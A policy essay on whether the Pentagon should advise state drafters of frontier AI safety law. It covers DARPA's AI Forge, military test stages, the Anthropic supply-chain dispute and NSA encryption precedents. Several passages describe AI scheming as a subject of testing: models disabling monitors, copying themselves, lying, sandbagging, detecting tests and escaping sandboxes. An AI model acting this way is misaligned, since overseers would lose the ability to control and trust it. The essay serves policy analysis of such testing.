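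- Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does. One problem is how to trace the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps.
- Control covers ways of keeping a model to what people intend. Researchers are to design secure sandboxes, which are closed environments that an AI agent cannot leave, and ways to correct an agent while it is working.
- Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand deliberate attack, for example by someone who has planted harmful material in a model's training data.

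Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the research problems after a workshop in January 2026. CAISI helped guide the choice. University teams will work on the problems, with access to the large models and computing power that they usually lack. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their capabilities, according to its *AI Forge* page. The first round of applications has closed, according to *AI Forge Research Forum*, a page on the website of the contracting software company GovSignals.

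State and federal drafters also face these problems. OpenAI lacked a secure sandbox when its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face in July. But the research plan is a list of questions, which is good evidence that the government does not yet have the answers. At this stage, DARPA can help drafters most by pointing out which duties no developer yet knows how to meet. For instance, if a bill required proof that an agent could never leave its sandbox, every developer would either break the law or make a claim it could not support.

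The plan also criticises the benchmarks that governments and companies now use. It states that fixed test results "do not credibly predict real-world performance", partly because a capable agent can work out that it is being tested and behave differently. DARPA wants tests that change the agent's surroundings without warning, testers who look for deception, and estimates of rare disasters as well as average performance.

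DARPA's criticism covers AI benchmarks in general, including any the Pentagon uses. It supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about how the Pentagon's Task Force Lima tested large models. The NSA's secret benchmark may have the same faults. A drafter who took DARPA's warning seriously would not make a legal duty depend on one fixed score.

CAISI's place in AI Forge matters for civilian control because it lets a civilian office follow the research from the beginning. If the research succeeds, CAISI could explain it to legislators, provided it still has the staff, and no state would have to approach the Pentagon.

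### Testing in stages

The armed forces test new equipment in stages. Planners first write a master plan that states the aims of the tests and the results they expect. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults under controlled conditions and check that they can switch the system off. Operational testing then puts the system in conditions close to real use, often with a red team playing the enemy.

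Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, wants the Pentagon to use these stages to look for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) list eight behaviours to test for. For example, a model might try to disable the software that monitors it, copy itself to another computer, lie about its actions, or deliberately do badly on a test so that people underestimate it.

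They also propose testing the safeguards around the model, such as a rule that a person must approve important actions, in case the model schemes and nobody notices. Red teams would try to get past these safeguards, first in a controlled setting. A model that did well would move on to harmless real work with unclassified information, and only gradually to anything sensitive. If it behaved suspiciously during this work, testers would return it to the controlled setting and investigate.

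The Pentagon would first decide how often a model could fail and still be acceptable. Pistillo and Stix admit that researchers are not close to knowing the right limit for scheming. Their sample requirement, which limits how many instances of a behaviour testers may find in a given number of hours, leaves the numbers blank. For now, they would use failure rates only to rule out models that are clearly unacceptable. They might set the limit at zero for some uses, such as warfare.

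The proposal comes from an organisation that does this kind of testing, so it would probably benefit if the Pentagon agreed. Its main idea still transfers well to civilian law. A bill could require developers to write down, before a test, what result would stop a release, and to give that document to a regulator. Developers could not then see a bad result and decide it was good enough.

The Pentagon can enforce such limits more easily because it is a customer. Pistillo and Stix suggest writing the limits into contracts for prototypes, so that a company whose model failed would not get the larger order. A state that regulates a model it is not buying has to rely on penalties.

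Congress has also been telling the department to improve its testing. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) picks out these sections from the defence bill for fiscal 2026, as the House passed it in December 2025:

| Section | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 224 | The Secretary of Defense may set up AI institutes, whose work could include ways to test systems before use |
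| 1512 | The department must write a policy on the cybersecurity of its AI, including tampering and jailbreaks |
| 1513 | The department must develop security standards that are stricter where the risk is greater |
| 1533 | A team under the chief digital and AI officer must develop a standard way of assessing models |
| 1535 | A committee must prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists, including how people could override it |
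| 6601 | The NSA director must identify weaknesses that hostile states could use to steal or sabotage advanced AI |
| 6603 | The chief AI officer of the intelligence agencies must set standards for testing models |

Most of these sections concern AI that the government uses, and they place no safety duties on a company that sells a chatbot to the public. Section 1533 is the most relevant to someone drafting a safety law, because such a law needs a standard way of assessing models. The section also shows that in December 2025 Congress did not think the Pentagon had an adequate standard for this.

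### A sample clause

Suppose a state bill required developers to test, before releasing a frontier model, whether it could materially contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack, and barred them from releasing it if the risk was unreasonable. DARPA's methods would help with only some of these terms.

They would help most with "materially contribute", which requires testers to know what an attacker could do without the model. SABER's first experiment provides this kind of baseline, and so does the fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran on the planted flaws. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, which is a fair measure of what they added. If a new model found 30 flaws and the fuzzer found the same 30, the model would have contributed little. The bill could therefore tell developers to compare the model with tools that attackers already have.

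The word "test" is too vague, because a developer could satisfy it by spending an hour asking the model a few questions. The bill could borrow from SABER and require independent testers to attack the model with different levels of access, from an ordinary customer's account to a stolen copy of the weights. The AI Cyber Challenge is a reason to set a minimum budget and running time as well, since a system may need many hours to find a difficult flaw.

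DARPA's contest would help less with "cyberattack", because the systems only had to find flaws and repair them. A system that can crash a program in a laboratory may still be unable to cut off a city's water. To test for that ability, testers would need a replica of the water company's control system and people who know how real attackers move through one. The NSA or a national laboratory could be a better adviser on this.

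These programmes measure how often a system succeeds at a task, but none can yet determine when an attack becomes "catastrophic". One of the limits in the FRONTIER Act is more than 50 deaths. Using a success rate to estimate the chance of that many deaths also requires estimates of who would attempt an attack, how often, and how well the victims would respond. AI Forge lists estimating rare disasters among its unsolved problems. Deciding what is "unreasonable" requires the kind of judgement that Starr, the nuclear engineer, wanted elected institutions to make.

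The result would be different for a clause about biological weapons. A baseline and independent testers would still help, but planted software flaws would not, and biologists would have to write the test. For a clause about loss of control, Apollo's list of behaviours would be a reasonable start.

### Known missions and public products

A military tester usually knows what a system is for. In SABER the ground vehicle has a destination, and the testers can measure how much an attack slows it down. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so a good result on one task is weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a drone. A civilian law therefore has to rely more on reports of what happens after release.

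The Pentagon and a civilian regulator also want different things from a model. Under the Pentagon's principles, a reliable system does what it is designed to do and avoids undesirable behaviour. Pistillo and Stix worry that a model might disapprove of its military user and secretly leak classified information to the press. Civilian bills often focus more on the user, who may want help making a weapon. A model that did whatever its user intended could pass a military reliability test and still be extremely dangerous on the open market. Drafters who borrow a military definition of reliability should add a test of whether the model refuses to help users make weapons.

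Military research also contains judgements about which risks are worth taking. AI Forge includes work on models that keep learning from new data while in use. An enemy could gradually corrupt these models, but according to the research plan, their benefits to military operations outweigh the risks. That may be right for a force whose enemy changes tactics every week, but a state regulating a medical chatbot could reasonably decide the opposite.

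Another difficulty is that researchers can correct a test after the results are out, while a law has to treat companies predictably. DARPA first announced that the final of the AI Cyber Challenge had 70 planted flaws and later reduced the number to 63. This raised the systems' success rate from 77 to 86 per cent, although they had found the same 54 flaws. The correction did no harm in a contest, but if a law had applied to any system that found more than 80 per cent of the flaws, a system with those scores would have come under it after its developer had been told that it was exempt. A statute that relies on a test needs a procedure for correcting errors and time for companies to adjust.

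The contest also worked because the teams wanted to win. A developer facing a safety law may prefer its model to look less capable, and Pistillo and Stix warn that the model itself might deliberately underperform. A regulator using DARPA's test would need the right to inspect how the developer prepared the model and to have outside experts try to get better performance from it.

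## Whether the Pentagon can advise on companies it buys from

Like the developers, the Department of Defense has an interest in how a safety test turns out. It buys frontier models from the companies the rules would bind and wants few limits on how it uses them. In 2026 it showed it can punish a supplier that insists on limits. A legislator who asks the department for advice is consulting a customer whose interests match the public's on some clauses of a safety bill and conflict with the public's on others.

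### What the department buys

Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the Pentagon had four contracts with frontier AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic held one of them, a two-year agreement that the Chief Digital and AI Office awarded in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In May 2026 the department announced that eight companies had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use": Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Anthropic was not among the eight, and Vincent does not say how much the agreements are worth.

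The department has quickly come to depend on such products. Emil Michael, its research chief, says that about 1.7 million of its 3.5 million people now use AI, up from 80,000 a year earlier, according to Infobae. He prefers American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, though he concedes that none is yet at the frontier. Open-weight models suit a buyer that dislikes suppliers' conditions, because it can use them without asking the maker's permission. The department therefore has a stake in how strictly a safety bill treats these models.

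The contracts are small relative to the developers' size. CNBC put Anthropic's value at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. Losing the department's goodwill can cost a developer far more than losing a contract, because defence contractors and other federal agencies may also stop buying from it. Anthropic told the court that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. The company made this estimate in its own lawsuit, but the government did not rebut it.

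### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The Pentagon had known about these limits for some time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

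The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform for the whole workforce. It asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

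Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in emails to Michael, who was negotiating for the department. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

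The department's main reason was that it, not a supplier, should be in command. On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Amodei's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over the department. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders, in a December meeting, had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation could not realistically wait for an answer. There is also a democratic argument for the department's position, since voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

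The "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does. Executive Order 12333 already permits some bulk collection, so much of the surveillance that worries Amodei may be lawful. Congress could settle this by changing the law, and several Democratic senators have introduced bills to limit the military's own use of AI. Until one passes, a supplier's contract may be the only limit on some uses.

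At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, and it bars or limits the supplier's use in defence contracts. Judge Rita Lin later held it against the government that the threatened designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security while the threat to use the Act treated it as essential to national security.

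Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal power to order that boycott.

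### The negotiator who assessed the risk

The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence before the department can make such a designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. His four-page memorandum is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. In it he describes Anthropic as hostile and attributes the rise in risk partly to the company's statements to the press. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

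He told the court that reorganisations in 2025 had moved such assessments to his office, which had the necessary expertise. That may explain why he was chosen, but Lin found that nobody had amended the regulation. So in the first prominent case involving a frontier AI company, the department broke its own rule that the assessor and the negotiator must be separate. This matters to state legislators because technical advice from DARPA or the Super Intelligence Force could reach them through the official who negotiates with the companies.

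### Two rulings on the same dispute

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the two rulings can both stand.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
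| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because it did nothing covert | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Did officials punish it for speaking out? | Yes | No, they excluded it for refusing a contract term |
| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

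In California, Lin noted that the government had backed away from its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is on the department's systems. The government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and found no reason to suspect Anthropic. She left the department free to buy from another supplier.

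The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, interpreted a broader statute, FASCSA, which covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even though it acts with "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him. He thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

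Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that supported that worry. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency. In the other, Anthropic said that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. Lin took a different view of what appear to be the same incidents. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to solve the problem. An executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the military operation, and Amodei then assured the department that the company had no objection.

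The evidence that Claude was unreliable is thin by Lin's account. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't establish that it was unreliable either. The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The two courts do contradict each other on motive, and the public record gives Lin's view considerable support. Hegseth denounced the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael complained about its publicity in his memorandum.

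Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had passed FASCSA to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

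Michael still holds his position on Anthropic. "They're definitely supply chain risks," he said on CNBC the day after the company's stock market debut, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic forbids using Claude to manage battles and develop weapons. But RedState's account of the September ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed, and Lin's order records only two refusals. If the terms have not changed since, Michael made them sound much stricter than they were, and a legislator who relied on his description would have misunderstood the dispute.

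### Export controls and the word "cooperate"

It is unclear how the Commerce Department came to impose its June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Michael says the government imposed them two hours after Anthropic refused to withdraw a model that the government believed someone had breached. Infobae notes that The Next Web, which relayed this account, had not independently confirmed it. Michael is a party to the wider quarrel with the company, so the refusal and the timing should be treated as his version of events.

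Even if he is right, the controls may have been justified, because a government has good reason to move quickly when it learns that attackers have broken a powerful model's safeguards. But The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that in October Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate with the government. "Cooperate" could mean withdrawing a dangerous model or accepting a contract. The June episode does not prove that officials have used export controls to get better terms from a supplier. A company bargaining with Michael would still have to consider that possibility, although the Commerce Department would make the decision.

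Michael also said in that interview that existing laws are more than enough for AI companies, which is blunter than anything he said in Napa. He based this on his own reading and on what Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had told him. His opinion may be sincere and unrelated to his role as a buyer, but the sponsor of a new safety law should not expect neutral drafting advice from an official who thinks the law is unnecessary. Michael does say he will treat Anthropic fairly in the task force's work.

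### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI kept the Pentagon's business while restricting some uses of its technology. In a statement of principles on 8 July 2026, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said that its contracts with the department rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions". It also said that the role of AI companies is to help "inform those decisions, not make them alone". OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

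The first two limits are much like the ones the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic, so the subject of the restrictions can't fully explain the quarrel. One possible difference is who interprets them. If officials decide whether a use is allowed, the supplier has no veto of the kind Hegseth objected to. Another possible difference is the wording, since a ban on using AI to "direct" a weapon could still allow AI to propose targets to a human operator. Amodei told his staff in February that the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the department were "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just announced a Pentagon deal. Lin's explanation was that Anthropic had embarrassed the department in public.

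Whichever explanation is right, Michael has not applied his reasoning evenly. On CNBC he argued that a company whose terms forbid some military uses is a supply chain risk, because the department and its contractors need those uses. That argument would make OpenAI a risk too. The department evidently accepts some limits, which should make it easier for legislators to ask which ones and why.

People also move between the two organisations. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic work on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense. Such moves are common in Washington and bring useful knowledge. They also mean that a legislator who hears the same advice from the department and one of its suppliers may not be hearing two independent opinions.

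### Purchasing as a form of regulation

A large customer can regulate its suppliers without a safety law by writing conditions into its contracts. Companies that want the money comply, and some then apply the new practice to all their products because running two security systems costs more than running one. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the Pentagon to use its buying power this way. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue reporting rules for large AI contractors.

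The bill's rules would apply to a company only if it met several conditions, the main one being that its AI deals with the department are worth $100 million or more. All four of the 2025 contracts have ceilings above that amount, but a contract worth "up to" $200 million may end up worth much less, so it matters whether officials count the ceiling or the amount they spend.

Covered companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can reach a model's weights, how they protect it, and whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged anything. They would also report when a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. Developers change their models often, so a six-month-old description of the safeguards might fit a model that the department no longer uses.

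The deadlines depend on the type of event. A company that discovered that a thief had copied its model's weights would have 72 hours to notify the department. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, but those seven days would start only when the company found that the problem was "material". If an engineer noticed that an agent had disabled its monitor, the company could spend three weeks deciding whether that was material and still have another week to report it. A state drafter who copied the clause could close this gap by starting the seven days when any employee first noticed the behaviour.

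Banks presents the bill as protection against spies and insider threats, while Gillibrand speaks of a Pentagon deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Their agreement suggests that a safety duty can attract wider support when it is a condition of selling to the government. Courts also usually give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, though Lin's ruling shows this freedom has limits.

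Regulation by contract applies only to companies that sell to the buyer. The department has been removing Claude from its systems. If Anthropic stays excluded, it would probably fall outside the bill, although it makes some of the most capable models. A developer with no interest in defence work could ignore the rules. The three state laws on frontier AI avoid this problem because their computing thresholds apply regardless of who buys the model.

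The reports would also go to the Pentagon, and the public might never see them. A hospital that used the same model as the army would not necessarily learn that the model had evaded its safeguards. The bill could therefore fill part of the gap while Congress debates a general law, but it could not replace one. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Where buyer and public agree

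One argument for letting the Pentagon advise is that customers often make good safety advisers. An airline wants aircraft that do not crash, and it may know more about their faults than the regulator does. The Pentagon similarly has strong reasons to want AI models that work, partly because it cannot always switch suppliers during a war.

The Pentagon and the public have almost the same interest in preventing the theft of AI models. Someone who steals a model's weights can strip out the safeguards and use the model against a military network or a hospital. The department also has experience vetting suppliers and protecting secrets, which a state legislature lacks. The list of reportable events in S. 5601 would need little change to work in a civilian bill.

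The same is true of sabotage. Michael warned in the memorandum that a model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that its behaviour could drift as developers updated it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was more likely than anyone else to cause such problems, which makes them better suited to a general rule. The department already tests for some of them. Before it approves a new version of Claude, it and its cloud suppliers give the model realistic tasks and compare the results with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A civilian law could likewise require an independent test of each major new version, because a model that passed last year may no longer be safe.

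Ordinary mistakes are another shared concern. A model that misreads an intelligence report could also misread a patient's notes, and people who have measured such errors in one setting can help design a test for the other.

### Where they part

People who agree that models should be "reliable" can disagree about whether a model should refuse a request. The department considers a model that declines a lawful order to have failed, which is what Katsas meant by a system that might fail to engage. But many safety bills depend on models refusing some requests, such as requests for help with a nerve agent. Anthropic also appealed to reliability when it argued that Claude made too many mistakes to control weapons on its own. Both sides could therefore support a clause requiring "reliable" models and expect opposite behaviour from them.

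Katsas's interpretation of FASCSA could make this disagreement a practical problem for states. If a state required developers to train their models to refuse certain requests, a developer that obeyed would be deliberately shaping how its product works. On the majority's reading, that is "manipulation", whatever the developer's motive. The Secretary of Defense would still have to find a real risk to national security and show that no milder remedy was available. The developer could also sell the department a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. A designation would be far from automatic, but a developer with large defence contracts might well cite the risk of designation when lobbying against the requirement.

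The department would have its own reason to oppose such a clause, or at least to ask for an exemption for the models it buys. An exemption could be reasonable, because a military laboratory that develops protection against nerve agents needs answers that the public should not get. The FRONTIER Act already has a similar exception. But if the department advised a state to drop the clause for everyone, it would be putting its convenience as a buyer ahead of the public's safety.

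The department's interests as a buyer conflict even more sharply with the public's over limits on surveillance, since the department might use the capability that a privacy clause restricts. The two would probably also conflict over timing, because a mandatory pause for testing would slow the rapid adoption that NSPM-11 requires, unless the department could use models before the public did.

### What suppliers will say in a hearing

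The conflict of interest affects the companies' advice too. Legislators depend on developers for facts about their own models, and eight developers and suppliers now have classified agreements with a department that has excluded Anthropic, a competitor. A witness from one of these companies might hesitate to tell a committee that its model is too unreliable for some military use, because Anthropic said roughly that about Claude. Lin's order cites a brief in which 38 people who work on AI at major companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

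The chilling effect has been partial. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, though in their personal capacities, and OpenAI published its own limits after the designation. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment that would have barred federal agencies from retaliating against firms that, to reduce risks to Americans, limit how customers use their products. It failed along party lines in March, according to Newsmax.

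A state legislature can't stop the Pentagon from retaliating against a supplier, but it can make retaliation harder by changing how it asks for technical evidence. For example, it could require every developer above a threshold to answer the same written questions, so that no company has to volunteer an awkward answer.

A sponsor can also choose carefully which part of the department to ask. An engineer who tests models for hidden faults has less reason to please or punish a supplier than an official who negotiates with one. But the engineer may report to the negotiator, as DARPA's scientists ultimately do to Michael. The sponsor could therefore ask for the advice in writing, publish it, and have the adviser disclose whether their office buys from the companies concerned or has a dispute with any of them. That disclosure would seldom change the value of advice on a clause about stolen weights,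 but for a clause about what a model must refuse to do, it could be a reason to seek a second opinion from someone who does not buy the models.

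## Two precedents in encryption and atomic energy

For about fifty years, the NSA has advised the civilian agency that writes federal encryption standards, now called NIST. The NSA is expert in ciphers, but it also has an interest in weak ones because part of its job is to read other people's messages. It helped strengthen one of these standards and probably planted a secret weakness in another. Congress faced a similar mixture of expertise and self-interest in 1946, when it took control of atomic energy away from the Army but kept the armed forces as advisers.

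### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s, a banking customer asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. A thief who tapped the line could record the message that authorised a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM designed a cipher, and the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA provided technical advice. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) is an account by a member of the IBM team.

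DES scrambles a message 64 bits (0s or 1s) at a time, using a secret 56-bit key. It repeats the same step 16 times, each time mixing half of those bits with part of the key and looking up the result in eight small tables called S-boxes. An attacker could undo the rest of the cipher with algebra, so the security of DES depends on the numbers in those tables. The government published the tables but not the designers' reasons for choosing them, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

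In fact the designers were hiding the tables' resistance to an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, which they knew about by 1974. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The machine uses the same key for both, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them, and he can follow how the difference probably changes from one step to the next. If the tables make some changes much more likely than others, enough pairs of messages will reveal the key. IBM chose tables that kept those probabilities low. When the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir worked out the attack independently years later, they needed about 160 trillion chosen messages to break DES.

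IBM kept quiet about this after talks with the NSA. The attack worked against many other ciphers, and publishing the reasons for the tables would have revealed it to other countries.

Accounts differ on how much credit the NSA deserves for the tables. Coppersmith describes them as IBM's work. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, says the NSA suggested improvements to them. He was one of the outside experts whose reports appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. An encyclopedia article reproduced by SolarSPELL quotes a passage saying that the NSA worked with IBM to strengthen DES against everything except brute force, or trying every possible key.

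The exception mattered because, according to the same passage, the NSA also wanted a shorter key. IBM had planned on 64 bits, the NSA argued for 48, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 56 bits allow 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built a machine to search them. EFF said it cost less than $250,000, took under a year to build and tried more than 88 billion keys a second. The last column of this table shows how long trying every key would take at that speed.

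| Key length | Whose choice | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | The NSA's | 281 trillion | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | The compromise, used in DES | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |

The machine found the key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. The average search would take a little under five days.

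Nobody could have built such a machine so cheaply in 1977, but the DES key was barely long enough even then. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who also reviewed NIST's work, starts from NIST's 2013 decision that 80 bits of security were no longer enough. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a key 24 bits shorter, like the 56-bit DES key, stopped being adequate 36 years earlier, in 1977. NIST did not withdraw its support for DES until 2004.

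The reviewers disagree about whether the shorter key had an innocent reason. Felten knows of no technical justification and says a 64-bit version would have been just as fast. Steven Lipner of Microsoft says a short key made the cipher easier to build with the chips of the time. He also warns against judging a cipher by its key length alone. Lucifer, the IBM cipher on which DES was based, had a 128-bit key, but its original tables were so vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis that it was weaker than DES.

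The NSA's advice therefore left the public with a cipher that resisted clever attacks better than its predecessor, but that a rich enough attacker could break by trying every key. Critics could judge the key length at once because the arithmetic was public, but the reason for the tables was secret. For more than a decade they could not tell whether the tables were sound, and many wrongly suspected sabotage.

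### The Computer Security Act and the memorandum that followed

In 1984 the Reagan administration issued a directive that made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all US information systems and removed the Bureau of Standards from that role. An internal NSA memorandum, published in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, says the NSA "engineered" the directive.

The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988) gave the civilian work back to the Bureau, which wrote the standards for federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines only where it found them suitable. The Secretary of Commerce decided which standards would bind federal agencies. The President could overrule the Secretary, but could not delegate that power and had to announce its use in the Federal Register.

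The Act also created an advisory board with a chair and 12 other members. Eight of the 12 came from outside the government, and four of those eight could not work for companies that made computer or telecommunications equipment. At least one of the four federal members had to come from the NSA, so the agency could argue its case but not outvote the other members.

A year later, in 1989, NIST and the NSA changed the arrangement by signing a memorandum that set up a joint working group, with each agency choosing half the members. The group would review security techniques before the public saw them, to check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go to the President. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was settled.

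The NSA could therefore delay a civilian standard by not agreeing to it. Felten thinks that if the agencies treated the memorandum as giving the NSA a veto, the veto was improper and possibly inconsistent with the law. The passage that replaced it in 2010 keeps the review but doesn't freeze a standard in this way. An AI bill that put a civilian official in charge could run into the same problem if that official later signed an agreement with the NSA. The bill's sponsor could add a requirement that the official publish any such agreement.

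NIST also tried issuing a public standard that was partly secret. The Escrowed Encryption Standard of the 1990s used a cipher with a classified design, built into a sealed chip, and two government agencies held parts of a master key for court-ordered wiretaps. Companies and some members of Congress opposed it, and Lipner says it was dead by the early 2000s. This is the closest precedent for the NSA's classified AI benchmark. A large difference is that developers cannot refuse the label of covered frontier model, as companies could refuse to use the chip.

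### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers, because a key that someone can predict protects nothing. Computers produce these numbers with a generator, which turns a small secret value into a long stream of bits that look random. In the early 2000s NIST worked on standards for generators, partly through X9, a private standards committee for the financial industry. The NSA contributed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

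This generator uses two fixed values, P and Q, which the NSA supplied and anyone can read in the standard. But whoever chooses the values can give them a secret relationship. Someone who knows that relationship can work out the generator's internal state from its output and predict what comes next, including keys.

NIST had several warnings. In October 2004 its staff asked the company Cygnacom where the values came from, and learned that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005 members of X9 knew that the design allowed a back door. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was slightly biased. Discarding some of the bits would have fixed the bias and also made a back door impractical. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this and published the standard.

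NIST let users generate their own P and Q, but the standard advised against it, and a product needed the NSA's values to pass federal validation. The NSA argued that changing the values would waste existing investment. Preneel finds this argument very weak, because two computers can communicate even if they generate their random numbers differently. More than 50 validated products or components included the generator, and some versions of a widely used software library from the company RSA used it by default.

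In September 2013, documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of its revised standard.

Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA built the back door, though Felten thinks it highly likely. Lipner saw no clear signs in what NIST told the reviewers that either agency had deliberately undermined the generator. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he had too little information to tell whether it was complicit. The reviewers had not seen the full record because the NSA was still deciding which of its exchanges with NIST to release. The NSA also sent nobody to their main meeting.

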